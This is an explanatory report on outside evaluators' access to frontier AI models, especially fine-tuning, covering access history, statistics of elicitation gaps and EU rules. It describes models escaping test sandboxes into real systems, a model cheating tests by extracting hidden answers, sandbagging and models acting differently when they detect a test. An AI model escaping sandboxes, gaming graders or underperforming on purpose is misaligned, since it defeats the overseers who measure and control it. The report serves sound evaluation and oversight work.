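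Labs already vet some users of their riskier models and could vet evaluators' staff in the same way. Vetting can exclude people with a suspicious history, but it won't stop an honest person from losing a password. Non-disclosure agreements have a similar weakness, because labs can use them to seek penalties only after a leak has happened. Tlaie and Farrell add that such agreements shouldn't weaken protections for whistleblowers.

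Charnock and colleagues believe labs can probably manage the security risks with methods from other industries, but acknowledge that labs may lack staff with the right experience. They are probably right about the risk to the lab when evaluators train on custom data, since the weights never leave the lab's servers. The evaluator's privacy is harder to protect, because no one has shown that an enclave can handle this kind of training on a frontier model.

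### Tighter rules after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that in six runs, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers.

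Irregular, an outside evaluation company, ran the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding, the environment had live internet access, although Anthropic's prompt told the models that it had none. The models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but still had their safety training. The incidents are better evidence for the risk of accidents than for the risk of theft or deliberate misuse, because neither a malicious evaluator nor outside fine-tuning caused them.

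In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in another test, after researchers deliberately gave it internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* adds that the institute found no sandbox escape and no resulting harm.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. By August 31 it had resumed those run by outside partners, under new rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic asked these partners to:

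- run tests in a hardened sandbox, with no internet access by default, and check it before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, and confirm that each challenge has a solution
- state in every prompt which targets and actions the model may use
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and stop any run that goes out of bounds

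These rules made outside testing more demanding but didn't change how deeply evaluators could access the model, and they don't mention fine-tuning. The preparation also takes time that evaluators may not have. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July that some had only days with a model before release. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that better sandboxes help but are hard to secure against a model much smarter than the people who build the sandboxes.

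OpenAI's position in September was more general. According to Reuters, it said that labs and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing, and that labs should be able to protect sensitive information. That leaves each lab and evaluator to negotiate fine-tuning access.

The new caution could make reinforcement fine-tuning on hacking tasks especially hard to negotiate. Anthropic paused its own higher-risk reinforcement training for several weeks, and at the end of August some tasks were still waiting for manual review. A lab this cautious about its own training tasks would probably want to inspect an outsider's too. Anthropic's partners can do the required monitoring themselves without showing the lab their tests, but an evaluator who needed the lab to approve its training tasks would have to reveal those tasks.

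## What access have outside evaluators received instead?

Labs and evaluators have negotiated access one model at a time, usually settling on some way to query the model. The table lists the best-documented cases. "No" means the lab ruled out fine-tuning, and "not reported" means only that public descriptions don't mention fine-tuning.

| Evaluator | Model | When | Time with the model | Version and access | Fine-tuning |
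|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | GPT-4 | Early 2023 | Not stated | Several early versions, but not the final one | No |
| Unnamed groups | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Early 2024 | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 checkpoint, filters adjustable | No |
| Nine organisations, including METR | GPT-5 | Mid-2025 | 3 weeks at most | Early checkpoints and launch candidates, some helpful-only or base | No, by implication |
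| Unnamed groups | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 5 weeks at most | May 2025 preview, filters off | No, by implication |
| Unnamed groups | Grok 4 | 2025 | Over 5 weeks at most | Helpful-only or base | No, by implication |
| UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | About a week | Pre-release versions | Not reported |
| METR | Top internal models of four labs | February to March 2026 | Four-week assessment | Raw written reasoning | Not reported |
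| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Not stated | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, raw written reasoning | Not reported |
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 10 business days | Pre-release API access | Not reported |

### From GPT-4 to the 2025 survey

OpenAI stated in the GPT-4 system card, the safety document it published with the model, that ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 for the first of these tests and did not have the version that OpenAI released.

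Google also excluded fine-tuning from the outside tests of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For 1.5 Pro, it gave outside groups a chat window and an API, and let them turn the safety filters down or off. Some groups worked on the model full time and others for one to three days a week, so the length of access is a poor measure of how much testing they did.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, with none between March 2023 and August 2024. Developers cooperated on 12 of them. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without the developers' permission. Even when developers cooperated, the report didn't always come out before the model's release. METR's report on GPT-4o came out almost three months after the model did.

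The best source for 2025 is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. It asked labs for the highest level of technical access they had given any outside evaluator. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported unfiltered access to a helpful-only model or a base model (one with no post-training). xAI reported the same level for Grok 4, and Google reported black-box access to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filters off. Fine-tuning is deeper access than any of these, so the answers imply that no outside evaluator could fine-tune these models. But the answers are self-reported, and Google and xAI didn't name their evaluators.

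About nine months after GPT-4's release, researchers from FAR.AI used early access to fine-tune the closed model. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that as few as 15 harmful examples could remove its core safeguards. The researchers were studying how attackers could abuse the fine-tuning service, not how capable GPT-4 could become at a dangerous task.

### How long evaluators had

The UK AI Security Institute got access to an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model. Charnock and colleagues say in one place that the institute and Apollo had "less than a week" with the model, and in another that they had one week. Both evaluators were looking mainly for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or attempts at self-preservation, and for signs that the model detected it was being tested. Fine-tuning may therefore have been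 less useful to them than to an evaluator measuring hacking skill.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build tools for a particular model or rerun tests that failed. They fall back on public benchmarks and prompts they already have. Fine-tuning would take up some of that limited time. An evaluator with one week could do it only by preparing the training data and practising on an older model beforehand, so Anthropic would probably have had to offer more time as well as more access.

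Other labs gave longer access, though the survey recorded only the longest period any one evaluator received. The longest was between two and three weeks for GPT-5, between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for Grok 4. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5 widely before the outside tests finished, whereas xAI reported that its outside tests ended before broad internal use began.

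A year after Sonnet 4.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the time the EU's code of practice for AI developers suggests for most evaluations. It ran five tasks to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Diario TI reported in *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* that METR found moderate gains over an earlier Claude model and thought it unlikely that Opus 5.5 could fully automate AI research.

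### What the substitutes add

Turning off safety classifiers and removing trained refusals solve different problems. A model may still refuse with its classifiers off, and a classifier may block answers from a model without trained refusals (a "helpful-only" model). An evaluator who can switch the classifiers on and off can also measure how much they block by asking the same questions both ways. Labs may already have a helpful-only version to share. Anthropic used one to test how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

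Access to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, helps evaluators see why the model failed. It can show that the model misread the task, decided not to help, or planned to do badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped persuade METR that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

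Reading a model's reasoning is the closest substitute for fine-tuning when evaluators are worried about sandbagging, but it works only if the model writes down what it is doing. Cedar, the sandbagging model in the UK institute's contest, had learned to underperform without having to reason about it. METR found no sign of sandbagging in the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model it evaluated in November 2025, but called its evidence weak.

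Token probabilities make some measurements much more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question with probability $p = 0.6$. An evaluator who can only query the model sees a right or wrong answer each time, and after $n$ attempts the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Estimating a probability of 0.6 by repeated sampling, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes 2,400 attempts. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can read the 0.6 from a single query. The saving is smaller when the model reasons first, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning it wrote. A more precise score still measures only the ability the model shows, so it would understate what a sandbagging model can do.

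Earlier checkpoints let evaluators start before the lab has finished the model. METR read failed attempts by an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that some tasks were broken or ambiguous. Dropping seven of them raised its estimate of the later model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Checkpoints might also expose a suppressed skill. If an early version did much better on a hacking test than the final one, the evaluator would have good reason to ask what the lab had done in between.

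Evaluators can also raise a model's score without training by improving the software around it. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, though going beyond 5 million helped only modestly. METR also tried running the model in Codex, OpenAI's own software for coding agents. The model did much worse there, with a time horizon of less than an hour, probably because OpenAI designed Codex for a different kind of work. So a lab's own tools don't necessarily produce a model's best results on an outsider's tests.

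### Taking the lab's word

METR also asked OpenAI for assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI told METR, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities
- it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results

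METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. The first and third cover much of what an evaluator would fine-tune a model to find out.

Assurances are easy for a lab to give and can cover things no outside test could reach, such as how the lab trained the model. The lab would also risk its reputation by giving a false one. But a lab can only vouch for what it knows. If nobody at OpenAI has tried to train the model on long hacking operations, the company could truthfully say that it knew of no technique that would greatly improve the results.

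### Access to internal models and records

In 2026 METR began to get more information from inside the labs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but couldn't have made it hard to shut down.

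This assessment wasn't tied to a product launch, so it could cover models not yet available to customers, which suits a risk that begins with internal use. METR's description of the access mentions querying models and reading company information, but not training the models.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, unlike under some of METR's earlier agreements, but they could redact non-public information about themselves and could drop out without METR telling anyone. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it pushed back on relatively few redactions. An evaluator in that position may also hesitate to insist on fine-tuning, although METR doesn't say that this happened.

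METR then spent 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

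Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 times using internal data from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. It said this figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR could not have made this correction with access to Haiku 5.5 alone.

However, readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including some awkward for Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the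 company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Company records can show things that fine-tuning can't, such as whether research is speeding up. They are less useful for finding a model's skill that the lab has missed. The most relevant records would be the results of the lab's own fine-tuning experiments on that skill, if it had run any.

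### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was preparing to release in the summer of 2026. METR (2026) lists API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It doesn't list token probabilities or fine-tuning. METR couldn't say how capable the model was, even with this access.

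The difficulty was cheating. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had run with the same basic software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. On another it used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests that would grade it. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

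| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimates are so far apart because of how METR calculates them. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A simple version of that curve is

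$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half.

METR roughly expects models to reach 80% success on tasks a quarter as long as their 50% time horizon, which fits $\beta = 1$. With that value, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete about 41% of tasks that take a person 16 hours, and one with a horizon of 270 hours would complete about 94%. So a few attempts on the longest tasks can move the estimate from one end of the range to the other. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of those tasks.

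Reading the chain of thought can help an evaluator catch a model cheating, but it doesn't reveal whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR therefore had no good way to decide whether to count such attempts as failures or successes. The choice had hardly mattered with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because counting cheats as successes moved the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

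METR might have gained a little by fine-tuning Sol on honest solutions and rerunning the tests. But someone would have had to write demonstrations for tasks that can take a person a whole day, and the training might have taught the model to hide its cheating better. Reinforcement fine-tuning on tasks with the same bugs would have rewarded the cheating. Fixing the bugs would be a more direct remedy. Clearer rules would be too, since METR thinks the wording of its prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

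The tests were also too short. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. A horizon of 71 or 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation far beyond anything METR had tested. An evaluator with full control of the weights would have the same problem until someone wrote longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure in public models generally, not only in Sol.

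METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own results. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, and warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

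## What can an evaluation without fine-tuning establish?

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol was negative, and it is much harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. If a model breaks into a test network, it has the skill to do so, unless it cheated or repeated a memorised solution. If it fails, the evaluator learns only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts used. Someone with better prompts or tools, or more attempts, might get further, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

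OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, describes any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that these tests are meant to find an upper bound. The objection is fair, because a lab that releases a model because of a low score is assuming that the model can't do much better.

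*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves, in a formal, idealised model of testing, that an AI system with an ability can behave exactly like one without it. Anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating. The proof shows only that such behaviour is possible, and in practice low scores often have more ordinary causes, such as badly designed tools. Evaluators should at least report the prompts, tools and training behind a score. Without these details, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

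### Thirty tasks out of a hundred

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks and the model solves 30. The lab has promised extra precautions for any model that can solve 50% of tasks like these. (The numbers are invented.) The 100 tasks are a sample of the many that the evaluator could have chosen, so the score is an estimate, with a 95% interval of roughly

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100}} = 0.30 \pm 0.09,$$

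or 21% to 39%. The whole interval is below the threshold, and the evaluator might be tempted to report that the model is safe on this measure.

But the interval only describes how the model would do on more tasks with the same prompts and tools. If fine-tuning would add 15 points, this elicitation gap raises the upper end to 54%. An evaluator who can't fine-tune the model and thinks the gap could be anything from 0 to 15 points should report a range of 21% to 54%.

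Testing more tasks narrows the sampling interval. The table assumes that the model keeps solving 30% of them.

| Tasks | 95% interval | Upper end with a 15-point gap | Largest gap that stays under 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.0% to 39.0% | 54.0% | 11.0 points |
| 1,000 | 27.2% to 32.8% | 47.8% | 17.2 points |
| 10,000 | 29.1% to 30.9% | 45.9% | 19.1 points |

With 1,000 tasks, the upper end drops below 50% even after the evaluator adds 15 points. More testing would therefore be enough if the evaluator knew that the gap was at most 15 points. But more tasks of the same kind don't show how the model would perform after training. If the gap could be 20 points or more, no number of tasks would be enough.

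### Safety margins

Evaluators can allow for the gap by adding a safety margin to the score. In an example protocol from METR (2024), the evaluator repeats the tests until the 95% interval is below the threshold, correcting for the choice of when to stop. If the interval doesn't get below the threshold, the evaluator assumes that the model is above it. The evaluator then adjusts the score for what better elicitation or further training could add. METR suggested separate thresholds for holding the weights, using the model internally, deploying it and building a stronger version.

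It is hard to know how large the margin should be. In a study of GPT-4, METR (2024) found that OpenAI's post-training had raised success on 195 fairly easy tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's own work on prompts, tools and a system for choosing among possible actions added another 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Adding 8 points would put the invented model at 47%, and adding 26 would put it at 65%. The smaller figure is the better guide for a model that the lab has already trained well. It could still be too small, because METR could do only supervised fine-tuning through OpenAI's API and thought that more flexible fine-tuning or access to the weights would probably allow significantly larger gains.

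Those figures come from models released in 2023. An evaluator needs a margin because it can't measure the gap in a new model without fine-tuning access. It could choose a very large margin, but it would then flag many harmless models as dangerous, and labs would have good reason to ignore it. Measuring the gap could therefore reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, and Charnock and colleagues expect both benefits from deeper access.

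Large margins were easier to accept when models were weaker. METR's protocol suggested that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk, even if the lab then scaled it up fourfold. Leading models now have time horizons well above one hour. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, though it used a somewhat different method.

An evaluator can also reduce the guesswork by reading the failed attempts. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) describe "spurious" failures, which have little to do with the model's ability and are easy to fix. Examples include refusing on ethical grounds and submitting an answer without checking it. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. If 8 of the invented model's 70 failures were spurious and were counted as successes, its score would rise to 38%, with an interval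 of about 28% to 48%.

This correction requires no training at the time of the test, although METR recommended at least some basic fine-tuning beforehand. The correction can't detect a skill that leaves no trace in a failed attempt. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

### Matching the test to the attacker

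An elicitation gap is dangerous only if someone, or the model itself, could close it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A test meant to represent a beginner with a chat window needs much less elicitation than one meant to represent a well-funded team.

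If customers will be able to fine-tune a model, a test without fine-tuning leaves out something they can do. Under its framework, OpenAI should test models with the access it expects attackers to have, for example by fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. The framework also lists making fine-tuning available as a change that can lead to a new review of an existing model. But Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI now decides whether its earlier findings still apply. If fine-tuning opens on the day of release, as it did with GPT-4.1, a review has to finish before launch to protect anyone from the start.

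Most customers can't fine-tune the newest models, and there is a good argument that evaluators of those models don't need to either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that a red team can stand in for human attackers if it is better than they are at getting the model to do dangerous work. Its example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try.

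Suppose attackers can only send prompts, which must get past safety classifiers. A skilled red team with good tools and a helpful-only model without classifiers would already have better access than they do. If someone publishes a better prompting technique after launch, the lab can rerun the tests and restrict the model, because it still controls the servers. Testing a fine-tuned model would measure a version that no customer can make. It could also exaggerate the risk, since training on enough virology papers would raise almost any model's score on a virology test.

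This argument works for a closed model with secure weights, limited access and no tendency to hide what it can do. It is weaker when millions of people can use the model because, according to METR's guidelines, it is hard to bound what clever prompting and tools might achieve. Che and colleagues' use of fine-tuning as a cautious stand-in for undiscovered prompts would help in that case.

### Thieves and later training

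A red team that only uses prompts can't show what a group that stole the model's weights could do with it. The thieves could fine-tune the model without filters or monitoring, and the lab could not cut off their access. A group capable of stealing a frontier model might also have the money and skill to train it well.

A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, so a test in the last week before launch comes late. How much this matters depends on the lab's security, which an outside evaluator can rarely check in full. The risk of theft is a better argument for testing with fine-tuning than for giving outsiders fine-tuning access, because the lab could run the tests itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The case for outside access depends on whether the public can trust the lab to try hard enough and report what it finds.

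A similar problem arises when the lab itself trains the model further. Under OpenAI's framework, a fine-tuned version of a model that the company has found to be below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. This rule is safe only if the original finding allowed for capabilities that later training could add. The lab could instead retest each important new version, but that takes time and would have to happen before staff began using the new version widely.

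Events in 2026 made it harder to focus only on customers. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve, and promised to revise the framework. The company also applied its strictest security rules to work on its upcoming Astra models because they might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, in effect acting on an upper bound rather than waiting for proof of the capability.

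### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging causes a different problem, because the model can use the hidden skill without anyone fine-tuning it. A model that held back during a test might use the skill once it was working for real customers. Giving evaluators the same access as customers does not protect against that.

Redwood Research argues that a helpful-only model is adequate if its training removed whatever was causing the low scores. That is plausible if the cause was a general reluctance to do harm, which would probably have shown up during the helpful-only training. But a model that held back only on a few especially important tests could still do so after that training. The developer would then have to train the model on the dangerous task or show that sandbagging was unlikely.

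An evaluator can gather some evidence about sandbagging without fine-tuning, by checking whether the model can think of sandbagging as a strategy, whether its scores break with the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails easy tasks while solving harder ones. Redwood Research thought that models at the time could not sandbag so selectively. That is harder to assume now that Jang and colleagues have seen some frontier models reason about holding back.

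A model can time its bad behaviour better if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI auditing institute AVERI, describes experiments on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed o3's reasoning about whether it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

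Reading the chain of thought doesn't catch every case of evaluation awareness. Anthropic found it at a rate of 6.5% in the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects the results of black-box tests. It wants evaluators to have access to at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and versions of the model with reduced safeguards, and it also asks for access to internal activations.

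These experiments support the request for activations and the ability to edit a model's reasoning more directly than they support the request for fine-tuning. Researchers edited o3's reasoning and examined Mythos Preview's internal activity, and neither required an outsider to train the model. Fine-tuning is most useful for finding hidden skills, because training on correct answers might bring out a skill even if the model recognises the test. It is less suitable for measuring how often a model deceives people, because training can change that tendency, and the evaluator would no longer be measuring the model the lab plans to release.

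### Why the UK institute wants a fine-tuning API

UK AISI's case is more directly about capabilities. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for a fine-tuning API, a helpful-only model and the ability to switch safeguards on and off. The institute wants to bring out a model's full capabilities as far as possible so that it can judge how much risk the model poses and whether the existing safeguards are sufficient. A lab might choose safeguards that are adequate for a model that scores 30% on hacking tasks but not for one that could reach 54%.

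The institute used fine-tuning alongside better prompts, tools and settings, but admitted it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to approach what a well-motivated attacker could achieve. Both the institute and METR also mention the risk that a model has been adjusted to fail particular tests. Training the model on similar tasks might undo that adjustment.

### What late access costs

Suppose a lab gives an evaluator fine-tuning access on launch day and the evaluator needs four weeks. If the tuned model then solves 54% of the hacking tasks, the lab can still step up monitoring, restrict some customers or withdraw the model, but the result comes too late to affect the decision to release it. Customers have had the model for four weeks, and the lab can't recall any attack code they have written with it. Withdrawing a product that businesses rely on is also more disruptive than delaying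 its release, so a lab may want stronger evidence before it acts.

Developers can't withdraw a model once they have released its weights. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers should carry out elicitation tests before release if they will have no control afterwards. For closed models, it grants that restricting access is a rational hedge when a lab can't tell what others might get out of the model. A late result can still help with the next model. If fine-tuning adds 15 points to this model's score, the evaluator can base its next safety margin on a recent figure.

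### When fine-tuning is rushed

Early access won't help much if the evaluator has too little time to use it well. METR hoped a small, experienced team could complete its full elicitation process within a month. The UK institute allowed one to two weeks for tests with some tailored elicitation, and several weeks for its deepest ones. An evaluator with a week might manage only a few demonstrations and one or two training runs.

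Redwood Research describes several ways such an attempt could fail. Training on human demonstrations may make the model worse by teaching it to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. A sandbagging model might also notice that it hadn't written the demonstrations, imitate them during training, and go back to underperforming when it wrote its own answers. And if the evaluator has only ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model might be holding back on only one of the other five.

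A disappointing result could then do more harm than no result. Suppose a hurried training run raises the invented model's score from 30% to 33%. The new score is another lower bound, and the small gain may mean only that the training was poor. But the evaluator might conclude that the elicitation gap was only three points, drop the 15-point margin, and report an upper end of 42%.

METR's guidelines suggest first trying the procedure on a familiar model, or on a password-locked model like those Greenblatt and colleagues built. If the procedure recovers a skill the evaluator knows that model has, a small gain on the new model is better evidence that little remains hidden.

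## What would make fine-tuning access workable before release?

An evaluator with a tested procedure still needs a lab to let it fine-tune an unreleased model. Labs are already expected under European rules to involve outside evaluators before release, and since autumn 2026 some evaluators have worked inside the labs. But none of the published terms clearly guarantees them fine-tuning access.

### What the EU's code asks of labs

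The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a very large scale. Developers can show they meet these duties by signing and following the *Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and developers can prove compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

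Some of a signatory's duties are firm, while others depend on what is "appropriate".

| | Lab's own testers | Outside evaluators before release | Outside evaluators after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the lab must involve them | Always | Unless the model is no riskier than an accepted one, or the lab can't find anyone qualified | Unless the model is no riskier than an accepted one |
| What the lab must ensure | State-of-the-art elicitation, adequate access, enough time | The same | Free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
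| What it gives "as appropriate" | Activations, gradients, token scores, chain of thought | The same | The means of access, such as an API or on-site work |
| Where fine-tuning comes in | An example of good elicitation | The same, by extension | Not mentioned |

Under Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, labs must use techniques that minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging, "such as by" adjusting computing and tools and "conducting fine-tuning and prompt engineering". Fine-tuning is only an example here, because the drafters used "including", as defined in the glossary, for lists that set a minimum. But labs must also match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, so a lab that worries about thieves who could fine-tune stolen weights would have to fine-tune the model in its own tests.

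Appendix 3.4 lists the access that testing teams need, which does not include fine-tuning, and Appendix 3.5 extends the same access to outsiders. An evaluator could still argue for fine-tuning by combining the three appendices: outsiders test under the same standard as the lab's staff, that standard is state-of-the-art elicitation, and access must be adequate for the job. The text also supports the lab's possible reply that its own team had done the fine-tuning and that the outsider's share of the tests didn't need it.

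Evaluators have a weaker case for fine-tuning access after release, because Measure 3.5 specifies which versions they can use but doesn't mention training. Under the measure, a lab may not train on evaluators' test inputs or outputs without permission, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

Before release, a lab also needs an evaluator's express permission to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluator's tests. Fine-tuning would probably require some such permission, since the lab's machines have to hold the training file while the job runs. The two sides could agree on automatic deletion afterwards.

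The Code also gives labs a practical reason to allow fine-tuning. When a lab decides whether a model's risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and later improvements in capability. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning could help the lab justify a smaller margin.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission can ask for much more than a private evaluator can. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, 2026, lets it request a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing and make the lab switch off logs that would record their work. The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, but experts with the weights and the infrastructure could fine-tune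 the model.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed these powers on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. He also asked the Commission to spell out its right to test models without their safety measures, and to provide for longer evaluations of riskier models. The final article on access does neither explicitly. The Commission sets a time limit in each decision.

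This power is more useful as a backstop than as a routine way to test new models. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision each time, and METR or Apollo Research would benefit only if the Commission appointed them. Their experience might count against them, because the Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk wanted to overlook past ties until August 2028 because few qualified people lack them.

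### The level that includes fine-tuning

Evaluators have written their own standards, including AEF-1, in which the AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model. That would cover a model like GPT-4.1, which customers could fine-tune from its first day, but not GPT-5.6. Because the condition matches the test to what customers can do, it doesn't address stolen weights or sandbagging. It will also apply to fewer models as OpenAI closes its public fine-tuning service.

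Charnock and colleagues tie access to the model's risk. They propose three access levels and match them to the three standards that the Code's glossary allows for "appropriate" measures.

| Level | Fine-tuning | Time | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | None | At least 20 business days | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | On custom data, without filters | At least 20 business days | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
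| AL3 | With a custom loss function | More than 20 business days | More innovative | Step changes, or when release depends on the results |

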